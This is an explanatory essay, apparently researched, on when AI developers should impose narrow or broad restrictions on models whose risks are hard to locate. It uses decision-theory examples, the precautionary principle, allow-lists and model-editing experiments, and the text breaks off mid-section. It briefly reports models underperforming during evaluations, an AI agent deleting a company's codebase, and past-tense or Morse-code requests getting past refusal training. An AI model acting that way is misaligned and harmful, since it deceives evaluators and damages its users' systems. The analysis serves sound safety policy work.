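# Narrow and broad restrictions on AI systems when the location of the risk is uncertain

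## What narrow and broad restrictions are, and what may be unknown

When AI developers or regulators fear that a system can do something dangerous, they can impose a narrow restriction, which covers only the part they believe is dangerous, or a broad one, which covers much more to be sure of including the danger. A narrow restriction works only if they know roughly where the danger lies, and often they know little about that.

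Suppose a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text, which answers requests in text or code) has become very good at finding flaws in software. A company can use it to find and fix flaws in its own programs, but a criminal can use it to find the same flaws and break in. The model's developer could block only requests for a working exploit, meaning code that turns a flaw into an attack. More broadly, it could block every search for flaws, or everything that touches on security, including a student's question about how websites store passwords. The wording of a request often doesn't reveal the sender's purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced an access scheme for security professionals, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone who plans to repair the code or someone who plans to attack it.

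A capability like this is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both good and harm. Most worrying capabilities seem to be dual-use. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), argues that few harms are independent of context, and gives the production of child sexual abuse material as one that is. Its example of the more usual case is detailed knowledge of virology, which could speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon, depending on who uses it and why. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, includes cyberattacks through automated discovery of flaws among the risks that make a model a "dual-use foundation model". A model meets that definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

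A narrow restriction limits one capability, topic, group of users or activity, and leaves the rest of the system usable. A broad restriction also covers much that is probably harmless, to make it more likely that everything dangerous is covered. The difference is one of degree. For example, a block on all searches for security flaws is broader than a block on exploits but narrower than a block on the whole subject of security. To choose the narrower option sensibly, a developer needs targeting knowledge, which is evidence, even if inconclusive, that danger is more likely in one place than in another.

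### Coverage and precision

Coverage and precision measure how well a restriction targets dangerous cases. Coverage is the share of dangerous cases that the restriction catches (statisticians call this recall). Precision is the share of restricted cases that are dangerous.

Imagine that ten people each send the model a request about software security. Three of them mean to break into somebody else's system and seven are doing ordinary work. The developer could respond in several ways:

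| Restriction | Requests blocked | Dangerous ones among them | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, well aimed | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| Broad | 8 | 3 | 100% | 38% |
| Narrow, aimed blindly | 2 | 0.6 on average | 20% on average | 30% on average |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

The well-aimed narrow filter refuses no honest users but lets one attacker through, perhaps because the attacker described the attack as a repair. The broad filter stops all three attackers but also refuses five of the seven honest users. Which filter is better depends on how much damage one successful attack does compared with five refusals, and neither percentage measures that.

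The blind filter is narrow but uses no targeting knowledge. If the developer blocks two of the ten requests at random, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no attacker, so the filter has a 47% chance of stopping no attackers. More generally, blocking *k* of *n* requests at random gives an expected coverage of *k*/*n*, which grows only in proportion to the number blocked. Expected precision equals the share of dangerous requests in the whole batch (30% here), whatever the size of *k*. Targeting knowledge is any information that raises expected precision above that share.

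Real developers can't fill in such a table. They would need to know the intentions behind the requests a filter blocked to calculate its precision, and the number of attacks it missed to calculate its coverage.

### How a model acquires a skill, and how developers hold it back

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. Current models have billions or trillions of weights. The skill of finding flaws develops through training, and no engineer writes it into the weights by hand, so the people who built the model may not know where it is located.

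Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous and varied collection of text for weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training, on a much smaller scale, that uses selected material to adapt the model to a task or change how it behaves. One kind of fine-tuning, refusal training, teaches the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI gives theft of login credentials as an example of what its models learn to refuse. Refusal training changes the model's responses but may leave the underlying knowledge in place. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense got past such training, which would be unlikely to work if the knowledge were gone.

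A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that labels requests, outputs or training documents as allowed or restricted. It can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, and its developer can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. For example, Anthropic set the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 to block some requests that were probably benign, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

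Refusal training and classifiers protect best when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the classifier and try to train the refusals away. The only restrictions left are those the developer built into the weights, through its choice of training data or through later training, and further training may undo some of them.

### Five places where a risk may sit

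The danger can be located in several places because a harmful event follows from a series of steps. Somebody trained a model on certain data, the training produced certain weights, a user sent a request, and the system did something in response. A developer can intervene at each of these steps.

| Place | Narrow restriction | Broad restriction | What the narrow one requires the developer to know |
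|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove the documents that teach one hazardous skill | Remove a whole field, such as virology | Which documents produce the skill |
| Weights | Alter only the weights that hold the skill | Withhold the whole model | Which weights hold the skill |
| Requests | Block requests for working exploits | Block all requests about software security | How dangerous requests differ from harmless ones |
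| Users | Withhold the skill from people likely to misuse it | Withhold it from everybody | Who the users are and what they may lawfully do |
| Activities | Forbid an agent certain actions, such as deleting a database | Cut the agent off from the internet and from other systems | Which actions do the damage |

Researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities that emerge. Bengio and colleagues note that a model trained on virology papers may well be better at assisting with harmful biology, but whether a given document is harmful depends on context. In the research they review, filtering training data seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, so it may be hard to remove one skill this way without affecting related ones.

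The weights are harder still to restrict narrowly, because a network represents information across many neurons at once, which makes it difficult to isolate the parts responsible for one behaviour. Unlearning techniques retrain a model to lose specific knowledge, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports only "some progress" towards reducing certain hazardous capabilities in a targeted way.

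To restrict requests, the developer needs to know something about language and the subject, in this case how attackers and defenders phrase what they want, whereas to restrict users it needs to know who they are. Anthropic points out in an account of its cybersecurity safeguards that a tester hired to break into a client's network performs many of the same steps as a criminal, and that the two differ in who does the work and with what authorisation. Vetting can supply some of that knowledge, though a verified identity is only indirect evidence of good intentions. OpenAI reduces the number of classifier-based refusals for vetted defenders, so the tighter limits fall on everyone else.

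Activities matter most for AI agents, systems that use tools and pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a July 2025 incident in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. A rule against deletion would have prevented this, but programmers routinely delete files, so a useful rule has to separate ordinary deletions from disastrous ones. The broad alternative is sandboxing, or running the agent in an enclosed environment where it can't directly affect anything outside. Bengio and colleagues say sandboxing limits harm effectively but prevents the agent from carrying out some tasks.

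These kinds of knowledge are largely separate. A developer can block certain requests without knowing anything about the weights. Even if it has no idea how its model finds flaws, it can collect examples of requests for exploits, train a text classifier on them and use it to screen requests before they reach the model. So "nobody understands what goes on inside these models" is a good argument against relying on a precise edit to the weights, but a weak one against a narrow limit on requests.

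Conversely, an edit can be very narrow in the weights but affect users very broadly. Suppose interpretability research (the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts) found exactly the weights that hold the skill of finding flaws. Attackers and defenders share that skill. If all ten people in the earlier example depend on it, removing it would give 100% coverage and 30% precision, the same as a total block.

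Curl and Rozenshtein make a more general version of this point about law. Early rules, which apply to chip makers, computing providers and data suppliers, are blunter because nobody knows yet what people will do with the system. Later rules can target particular uses and leave others alone. But someone has to monitor those uses, which may be impractical at scale, and the duty may fall on companies with little money or motive to do it well. With open-weight models, the original developer has little control over this later stage, so ignorance about the data and weights is much harder to make up for elsewhere.

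### Three states of ignorance

"We don't know where the risk is" can describe quite different situations.

In the mildest case, the developer knows that the capability exists but not where it is located. For example, testers have watched the flaw-finding model find flaws, but the developer doesn't know which parts of its weights produce this behaviour. The developer often doesn't need to know, because it can restrict requests, users or activities instead.

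In a second case, developers suspect a dangerous capability but have not confirmed it. Several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because, according to Bengio and colleagues, testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. Better tests might reduce this uncertainty, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition of the research agenda, states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Models also sometimes perform below their real ability during an evaluation.

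Part of the trouble is that people disagree about what they are testing for. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two companies' thresholds for AI that does AI research. Anthropic's first threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's is met when a system's use has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A model might cross one threshold but not the other. The playbook also finds no consensus on which smaller skills make up such a capability, and notes that thresholds for single capabilities usually ignore the risk from several moderate capabilities combined.

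A developer with an unconfirmed suspicion at least knows which subject to restrict, but the suspected risk may not exist. If the model could not have helped anyone build a weapon, none of the blocked requests was dangerous in the relevant sense, and the restriction's precision was zero.

In the third state, nobody has thought of the capability. Training sometimes produces abilities that are hard to predict even with full information about the set-up, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people often discover unexpected ones after a system is already in use. Its example is a system that was found, only after release, to consistently give bomb-building instructions to users who asked in Morse code. This is a borderline case, because bomb-making was a familiar worry and only the success of requests in Morse code was unforeseen.

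A developer cannot write a classifier category for a danger it has not foreseen, or identify which documents to remove. Broad subject restrictions don't help much either, because blocking all of biology and all of cybersecurity gives no coverage of a danger in a field that isn't on the list. Restrictions that don't depend on subject could still protect against it, such as sandboxing, limiting access to fewer users, or using a less capable or less autonomous system where a task allows it. The last of these may sometimes sacrifice little, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that people very often don't need state-of-the-art intelligence for what they ask. The others limit harmless uses across the board to guard against a danger that the developer cannot name. Policymakers face the same difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence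 dilemma". Early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

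## Decision theory: when a narrow restriction is the better choice

A developer that doesn't know which topics are dangerous still has to decide what to restrict. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The worked example below applies this to narrow and broad restrictions, using illustrative numbers that don't describe any real system.

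### Equal suspicion gives all or nothing

Suppose a model can discuss 100 topics and exactly one of them is dangerous. Leaving that topic open will cause harm of 1,000, in some common unit such as millions of dollars. Restricting a topic prevents its harm but loses legitimate use worth 4, which developers can partly measure by counting wrongly refused requests. The developer has no idea which topic is dangerous, so each has a 1% chance of being the dangerous one and an expected harm of 10 if left open.

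Restricting a topic causes a loss of 4 and removes 10 of expected harm, a net gain of 6, whether it is the first topic restricted or the hundredth. If the developer restricts *k* of the 100 topics, the expected total loss is 4*k* + 10(100 − *k*), or 1,000 − 6*k*. Restricting none gives 1,000, restricting half gives 700 and restricting all gives 400, so the developer should restrict everything.

If each restriction costs 15 instead, the total becomes 1,000 + 5*k*. Each restriction then raises the total, so the developer should restrict nothing. At a cost of 10, all the options tie. Restricting ten topics picked blindly is never better than both restricting nothing and restricting everything, whatever the cost per restriction.

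The general rule is to restrict a topic when its probability of being dangerous, multiplied by the harm, exceeds the value lost by restricting it. If the harm is 1,000 and the lost value is 4, the threshold is a probability of 0.4%. If the lost value is 15, the threshold is 1.5%. When every topic has the same probability and the same lost value, the rule is to restrict all of them or none.

A narrow restriction is therefore the better choice only if expected danger or cost is uneven. Targeting knowledge makes expected danger uneven, but uneven cost can be enough without it. Suppose hardly anyone uses ten of the topics, so restricting them costs 4 each, while restricting the other ninety costs 15 each. Restricting only the ten unpopular topics costs 40 and leaves an expected harm of 900, for a total of 940, compared with 1,000 for restricting none and 1,390 for restricting all. The narrow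 restriction is the best available even though the developer doesn't know where the danger is and coverage is only 10%. Costs can also be uneven because each further restriction costs more than the last, for example if users tolerate a few refusals but leave after many. The developer should then stop when the next restriction would cost more than the 10 in expected harm it would prevent.

### What evidence is worth

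If the cost is again 4 for every topic, but testing leads the developer to put 80% of the probability on ten topics, each of those ten has an 8% chance of being the dangerous one and an expected harm of 80. The other ninety share the remaining 20%, which gives each an expected harm of about 2.2, so only the ten are worth restricting. Restricting them costs 40 and leaves an expected harm of 200, for a total of 240. Restricting everything would cost 400, so the test results reduce the total by 160.

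The saving depends heavily on what a restriction costs:

| Cost per topic | Restrict none | Restrict the ten suspects | Restrict all | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 220 | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 240 | 400 | 160 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 350 | 1,500 | 650 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

At a cost of 2, the developer would restrict everything with or without the evidence, and at a cost of 80, it would gain nothing by restricting even where the evidence points to risk. Evidence is most valuable between these costs, at the point where a developer without it would be indifferent between restricting everything and restricting nothing.

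Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out this way of valuing evidence in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He valued information by how much it improves the decision that someone makes with it. He objected to measures that use probabilities alone, because they treat news that you have lost all your assets as no more informative than news that you are having whale steak for supper, provided the two events were equally likely.

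His example is a company bidding for a contract, uncertain about its own costs and the lowest rival bid. The company's costs could be anything from 0 to 1 and the rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, which yields an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its exact costs beforehand would raise that by only 1/96, while learning the exact rival bid would raise it by 27/96, even though the rival bid's range is only twice as wide. Knowing the rival bid is worth so much more because it lets the company control whether it wins the contract.

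The same reasoning applies to research on AI models. A discovery about how a network stores its knowledge of virology could be excellent science and still have no value for this decision if the developer would restrict the same topics anyway.

Howard also used an imaginary clairvoyant to set an upper limit on the value of evidence. If a clairvoyant named the dangerous topic, the developer could restrict only that topic, reducing the total from 400 to 4. Research whose only use is to locate the danger is therefore worth at most 396 to the developer. The shortlist of ten provides 40% of that value.

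How reliable a shortlist has to be depends on the loss each restriction causes. Ten topics picked at random have a 10% chance of including the dangerous one. If each restriction causes a loss of 4, a shortlist of ten must have more than a 64% chance of including the dangerous topic before restricting only those ten is better than restricting everything. If each causes a loss of 15, the chance only has to exceed 15%, because restricting everything is then worse than restricting nothing, and the shortlist only has to improve on restricting nothing. Weak evidence about where the danger lies can therefore justify a narrow restriction when a broad one would do more harm than good. When a broad restriction is worthwhile, the developer needs much better evidence before narrowing it.

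### A cap on the remaining risk

The shortlist lowers the total from 400 to 240 but raises the remaining expected harm from 0 to 200. The 200 reflects an 80% chance of no harm and a 20% chance of the full 1,000.

Adding harm and the burden of a restriction into one total treats them as interchangeable, which is doubtful for two reasons. The people who lose a useful tool may not be the people whom an attack would hurt. A loss of 1,000 may also be more than a thousand times as bad as a loss of 1, if it bankrupts a company or kills people. A government or developer might therefore set a limit on the remaining risk and choose the least burdensome restriction that stays within it.

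Howard himself defended a limit of this kind in *On Making Life and Death Decisions*, a 1980 essay in Howard and Matheson's collection. He argued that nobody may impose a large risk of death on someone else without consent, however efficient that might be. Society's experience would set the maximum. Courts could forbid anything riskier unless whoever imposed the risk could show they had insurance to cover the damages.

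In the example, a cap of 100 on remaining expected harm would force the developer to restrict 45 topics in addition to the ten suspects. The total would rise from 240 to 320, still lower than the total for restricting everything. With a cap of zero, the developer would have to restrict all 100 topics, so the shortlist would be useless.

The broad restriction also appeals to cautious people because it doesn't depend on the 80% being right. If the developer was overconfident and the true figure is 60%, the narrow restriction has an expected total of 440, and restricting everything would have been better.

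### Attackers who look for another route

So far we have assumed that restricting a dangerous topic stops all the harm from it. Real attackers might get around the restriction by describing an attack as a repair, or by splitting it into parts that fall under topics the developer left open. Suppose half of all blocked attempts succeed by another route through the same model. Then 400 of the 800 in expected harm that the ten restrictions would have prevented still happens, and the narrow total becomes 40 + 200 + 400 = 640. The total for restricting everything is still 400, because attackers have no open topic to move to, so the broad restriction is better.

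The narrow total, 240 plus 800 times the substitution rate, equals the broad total of 400 when the substitution rate is 20%. Above that rate, the developer does better to ignore its shortlist and choose the broad restriction, even if the shortlist is perfectly sound.

Political scientists and risk analysts have studied this problem in defence against terrorism. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, models a government that must divide its resources among possible targets. In his simplest setting, guarding one site does not protect any other. In another, the government can also spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. A narrow restriction is like guarding particular sites, and a broad one is more like border defence. Powell also considers a defender who is unsure which targets the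 terrorists prefer, and who is therefore in a similar position to a developer without targeting knowledge.

Bier (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, models this substitution explicitly. The attacker sees how the defender has spread its resources before choosing a location, so strengthening one location makes an attack on the others more likely. The defender can exploit this, and sometimes does best by leaving a location undefended. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, which applies a similar model, lists deflecting attacks to less important targets as a possible aim for the defender. Such deflection could justify the narrow restriction. If the attempts that succeed by another route do only a quarter as much harm, perhaps because attackers must use weaker tools, the break-even substitution rate rises from 20% to 80%.

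The comparison also depends heavily on whether the other route runs through the same model. If half of the blocked attackers turn to a competitor's model or an open-weight one, the broad restriction, like the narrow one, prevents only part of the harm. Its total becomes 400 + 500 = 900, because it still imposes its full burden of 400 but is only half as effective. The narrow total remains 640, so the narrow restriction is clearly better. If more than 60% of blocked attackers could succeed elsewhere, restricting everything would be worse than restricting nothing.

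A developer acting alone has little reason to consider the attackers its restrictions drive to competitors. Another paper called *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) finds that the defender in its model prefers to allocate resources centrally. By analogy, a regulator that could restrict every comparable model at once would remove some of the attackers' alternatives, though probably not the models people have already downloaded.

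Substitution is a much bigger problem with attackers than with accidents. Zhuang and Bier (2007) consider defence against both terrorism and natural disasters. Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can study a defence and plan around it. An AI agent that deletes a database by mistake is more like the hurricane in this respect, so a narrow rule against deletion might work well on it. However, an agent that pursues its task persistently could find another way to do the same damage.

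Substitution also affects how much evidence is worth. Howard found that his bidding company would gain 29/96 from learning both its own costs and the rival bid, slightly more than the 28/96 sum of their separate values. The difference can be much larger. Suppose the developer thinks the substitution rate within its own model is equally likely to be 0 or 50%. With only the shortlist, the narrow restriction has an expected total of 440, so the developer still restricts everything. The shortlist alone is therefore worth nothing. Learning only the substitution rate is also worth nothing, because without a shortlist the developer would restrict everything whatever the rate. With both, it can restrict narrowly when attackers don't switch routes and broadly when they do, for an average total of 320, so the two pieces of information are worth 80 together. Research that locates a danger without studying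 how attackers respond may therefore be much less useful than it looks.

### Restricting now and learning later

A developer can often start with one restriction and change it when better evidence arrives, unless its first choice was irreversible. The analysis so far has left out this option by treating the choice as permanent.

In the version where each restriction costs 15, restricting nothing (1,000) is better than restricting everything (1,500). Suppose these costs and harms accumulate evenly over ten years, and the shortlist of ten suspects arrives after one year. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can leave everything open for the first year, at an expected harm of 100, and then restrict the ten suspects for the other nine, which adds 315 for a total of 415. Restricting everything during the first year would cost 150 instead of 100 and raise the total to 465, so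 the developer should leave everything open until the shortlist arrives.

The better choice changes if the developer publishes the model's weights. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't restrict the ten suspects when the shortlist arrives, so the total stays at 1,000. Holding everything back for a year and then restricting the suspects still gives a total of 465, so it is now much better. A broad restriction is justified in this case, even though it wouldn't be worth keeping permanently.

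The advantage comes entirely from learning. A developer that expected to learn nothing would compare publishing now (1,000) with waiting a year and publishing then (1,050), and would publish now. The prospect of the shortlist improves the waiting option by 585. Economists call this gain quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considered decisions about irreversible development of a natural area. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

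With these numbers, waiting for the shortlist is worthwhile only if it arrives within about five and a half years. After that, the losses from restricting everything in the meantime outweigh the gain from waiting.

A broad restriction may also prevent the developer from getting the evidence it is waiting for. As Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. That may be reasonable for a valley, which biologists can study while it stays wild, but it is less so for an AI model, because people often discover unexpected abilities only after a system is in use. If the developer restricts everything and so learns nothing, it gives up a year of the model's benefits and then faces the same choice again. Internal testing, or release to a limited group,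 might produce some of the evidence while still allowing the developer to restrict the model later.

Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. The OECD notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy may be irreversible, and *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, argues that regulatory regimes are harder to undo than people expect. Suppose that, in the example, a one-year restriction on everything might become permanent, at a cost of 1,500. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance of that is below about 52%. A company can usually remove its own classifier more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, so the argument for a temporary broad restriction is stronger for companies.

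Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building up the expertise, information and legal powers to regulate competently later, and they would accept almost unlimited public spending on this. Howard's ceiling is a useful check on that spending, because even perfect information is worth only what it saves. But the ceiling rises with the stakes, and Winter and Bullock assume a real possibility that AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Their proposal also has to produce information before any irreversible release, because the new expertise couldn't undo one.

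### The precautionary principle

People who favour broad restrictions often appeal to the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle puts the burden of proof on those who create a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

In the example, the strong principle would restrict all 100 topics, because the developer can't prove that any of them is harmless. This is the right answer if each restriction costs 4. But the principle would also restrict every topic if each restriction cost 15, for a total cost of 1,500 to prevent an expected harm of 1,000. That is a reason to think the principle restricts too much. Sunstein goes further and argues that it gives no guidance at all, because every available step, including doing nothing, creates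 some risk to health or the environment and is therefore forbidden.

In software security, for example, if a developer stops everyone from using a model to find flaws, the people who would have repaired those flaws lose the tool too, and some flaws stay open for criminals to use. Suppose one of the 100 topics is protective, meaning that restricting it would cause harm of 1,000, and the developer doesn't know which one. Each restriction then loses 4 in use and adds 10 in expected harm. The total of 14 exceeds the 10 that a restriction prevents, so the developer should restrict nothing. The strong principle can't settle the choice, because it forbids both leaving a topic open, since it might be the dangerous one, and restricting it, since it might be the protective one.

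Precaution may have done great damage in the case of nuclear power. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory barriers kept it from being cost-effective, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. They also point out that hardly anyone would defend an unregulated private market in nuclear weapons, and they don't conclude that governments should leave dangerous technology alone.

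Winter and Bullock report two replies from defenders of precaution. The first is that the principle needn't take the strong form. The European Union's version weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. This avoids Sunstein's objection, but largely by turning the principle into the expected-cost comparison that the worked example already uses. The second is that it can still matter who has to produce the evidence. If developers must justify leaving a topic open, they have a reason to investigate it, whereas a regulator that has to prove danger first may have no access to the model.

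The other reply, made by some scholars, is that even a tiny probability of a harm great enough to be called infinite, such as the extinction of all life, outweighs any finite benefit. Sunstein agrees in *Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend resources on preventing a small chance of complete disaster, and that the precautionary principle might be seen as a plea for a kind of insurance. But he thinks the principle fails as a general rule, because there are risks on all sides.

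A possible catastrophe raises the standard of evidence for choosing a narrow restriction. The worked example can show this with a large but finite harm. If the cost stays at 4 and the shortlist still has an 80% chance of including the dangerous topic, a harm above 1,800 gives each of the ninety unlisted topics an expected harm above 4, so the developer should restrict them all. At a harm of 10,000, a narrow restriction makes sense only if the shortlist has more than a 96% chance of including the dangerous topic, compared with 64% at a harm of 1,000.

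The precautionary argument for a broad restriction works only if the restriction can't cause a catastrophe of its own. Winter and Bullock doubt that, arguing that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that restricting research in democracies may just leave it to authoritarian states. If both choices might lead to infinite losses, both expected losses are infinite, and the developer has to estimate probabilities to choose between them. This objection seems strong against a ban on developing advanced AI, where the lost benefits could be enormous. It is weaker against a company that blocks questions about a few pathogens, since the likely harm, delayed or abandoned research, is real but limited. So the precautionary case is strongest where the feared harm is catastrophic and the harm from the restriction is bounded and easy to reverse.

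### Allowing only what a use needs

The options so far are block-lists (also called blacklists), which allow everything except what the developer closes off. A developer can instead use an allow-list (or whitelist), which blocks everything except what a particular use requires. In *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, Stephen Casper (2023) argues for more use of allow-lists. He writes that in high-stakes settings, a language model should contain only the knowledge its intended application needs.

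Casper uses the term "scoping" for limiting what a model can do. Active scoping makes a model incapable of specific undesirable things, so someone has to name them. Passive scoping makes it generally incapable of anything except the task the developer adapted it for, because it either forgets the rest or never learned it. Casper stresses that many systems need a broad range of abilities, so he isn't calling only for very narrow AI. But no system needs every ability. For example, a text-to-image model can be useful without being able to make deepfake pornography of real people.

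His main reason is that developers can't anticipate every failure. Unlike a block-list, an allow-list can exclude dangers nobody has identified, and it usually does, because most of them lie outside what a given application needs. An allow-list is one of the few responses available when nobody has named the capability to worry about.

In the worked example, suppose a bank wants a model to answer customers' questions and needs only 5 of the 100 topics. The bank loses almost nothing by closing the other 95. The remaining expected harm is 5 × 10 = 50, and coverage is 95% on average, although the bank knows nothing about where the danger lies. This is an extreme form of the case of uneven cost. The bank can decide which topics to close from its own needs, which are much easier to learn than the location of the danger.

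An allow-list does have gaps. The dangerous topic may be among the five allowed topics. For example, a security firm that needs a model to find software flaws has to allow a skill that worries others. Casper also concedes that models can probably learn to do harmful things from data that seems benign, since many capabilities are dual-use. A reader of his post gives the example of a model that learns to advise on biological weapons from ordinary biology textbooks, even though no single passage in them is hazardous.

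Dangers that arise from combinations aren't necessarily an argument against allow-lists, however. Suppose the harm requires two topics together, and any of the 4,950 possible pairs is equally likely to be the dangerous one. The bank's five topics contain only ten pairs, so the chance that it has allowed the dangerous pair is about 0.2%. The all-or-nothing result also fails for combinations. If each restriction adds 4 to the total and nobody knows which topics to target, closing 80 topics at random gives a total of about 358. This is a little better than the 400 for closing all of them, because most pairs then include at least one closed topic, but closing 80 topics is still a broad restriction.

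A model trained only on harmless material may not recognise harm. It might fail to detect that someone is manipulating it, or that an innocent-looking request is part of an attack. This is a fair objection to removing knowledge from a model that has to screen requests by itself, but it matters less if a separate classifier, trained on harmful examples, does the screening.

The biggest difficulty with a broad restriction is the value it removes from general-purpose systems. People use the same assistant for tax questions, poetry and debugging, and its developer can't list their needs in advance. Suppose all 100 topics matter equally to somebody, and closing each one loses 15 units of value. An allow-list of five then loses 1,425 and leaves an expected harm of 50. The total loss of 1,475 is far worse than the expected harm of 1,000 from leaving everything open. Gaps in the two kinds of list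 also affect different people. An incomplete block-list lets through a danger that nobody foresaw, while an incomplete allow-list turns away people with legitimate uses that weren't anticipated, and a general assistant may have a great many of those. Casper acknowledges that models trained on tightly selected data might also not be capable enough to adapt to many of the applications people want.

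One compromise is to train a general model and restrict each deployment separately, so that the bank gets its five topics and a hospital gets a different five. A reader of Casper's post suggests something similar, with switches that turn categories of behaviour on or off for each request. The compromise keeps most of the value of a general system, and each customer needs to know only its own requirements. But the underlying model still has all its abilities, and Casper warns that these can resurface through jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) or further training. Limits on specific deployments also don't make the general assistant safer.

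## Experiments on trained models: finding a capability and removing it

Removing a dangerous ability from the weights would be more thorough than limiting individual deployments, and it is one of the few options for an open-weight model. A developer who wants to remove only that ability needs to know which weights produce it. Developers might find this out through localization, which is the use of interpretability to identify the parts of a model that store or produce a given piece of knowledge or skill.

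Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Some researchers think MLPs work a little like lookup tables for facts.

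### Tracing where a fact is stored

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a well-known localization method, causal tracing, in 2022. The idea is to damage the model's input, repair one part of the computation, and see how much of the right answer comes back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

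1. Run the model on the prompt and save the list of numbers for every token at every layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. It has lost track of which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt once more, but at one token and one layer, replace the noised numbers with the saved ones. Let the remaining layers continue from there.
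4. Subtract the noised probability from the new probability. The difference is the tracing effect for that token and layer.

Repeating the last two steps for every token and layer shows where the model carries information about the fact. Researchers often divide the tracing effect by the total drop that the noise caused, so that 0 means the repair did nothing and 1 means it restored the original probability. If repairing one spot raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the scaled effect would be 0.5. In practice, researchers repair several neighbouring layers at once.

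Meng and colleagues found that early layers had the largest effects on average and chose which layers to edit on that basis. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites part of a single MLP so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. It seems reasonable to change a fact by editing the place that holds it.

Hase and colleagues tested that assumption one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could already state correctly, then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If the assumption were right, edits at layer 6 should have been less effective for those facts.

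They measured success by how much an edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that takes the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 75%. At layer 6, ROME scored 99% on average, and the correlation between a fact's score and its tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

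ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. That can't fully explain why tracing helped so little, because Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was no more useful when the goal was to erase a fact by making the true answer less likely, which is closer to what a developer restricting a model would want.

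Their tentative explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. An edit to another layer can then override what those layers contribute. They conclude that where information is stored is a different question from where to intervene, not that causal tracing is wrong about where it is stored. They also think interpretability will probably improve editing eventually. Their experiments covered short factual statements in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they located facts only to the level of whole layers.

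### Whether a successful edit reveals the location

Researchers also use editing to check claims about where a model encodes something. If changing a component makes a model more truthful, that component still may not encode truthfulness. Similarly, if a developer edits a few components and the model no longer helps with cyberattacks, the capability may not be located in those components.

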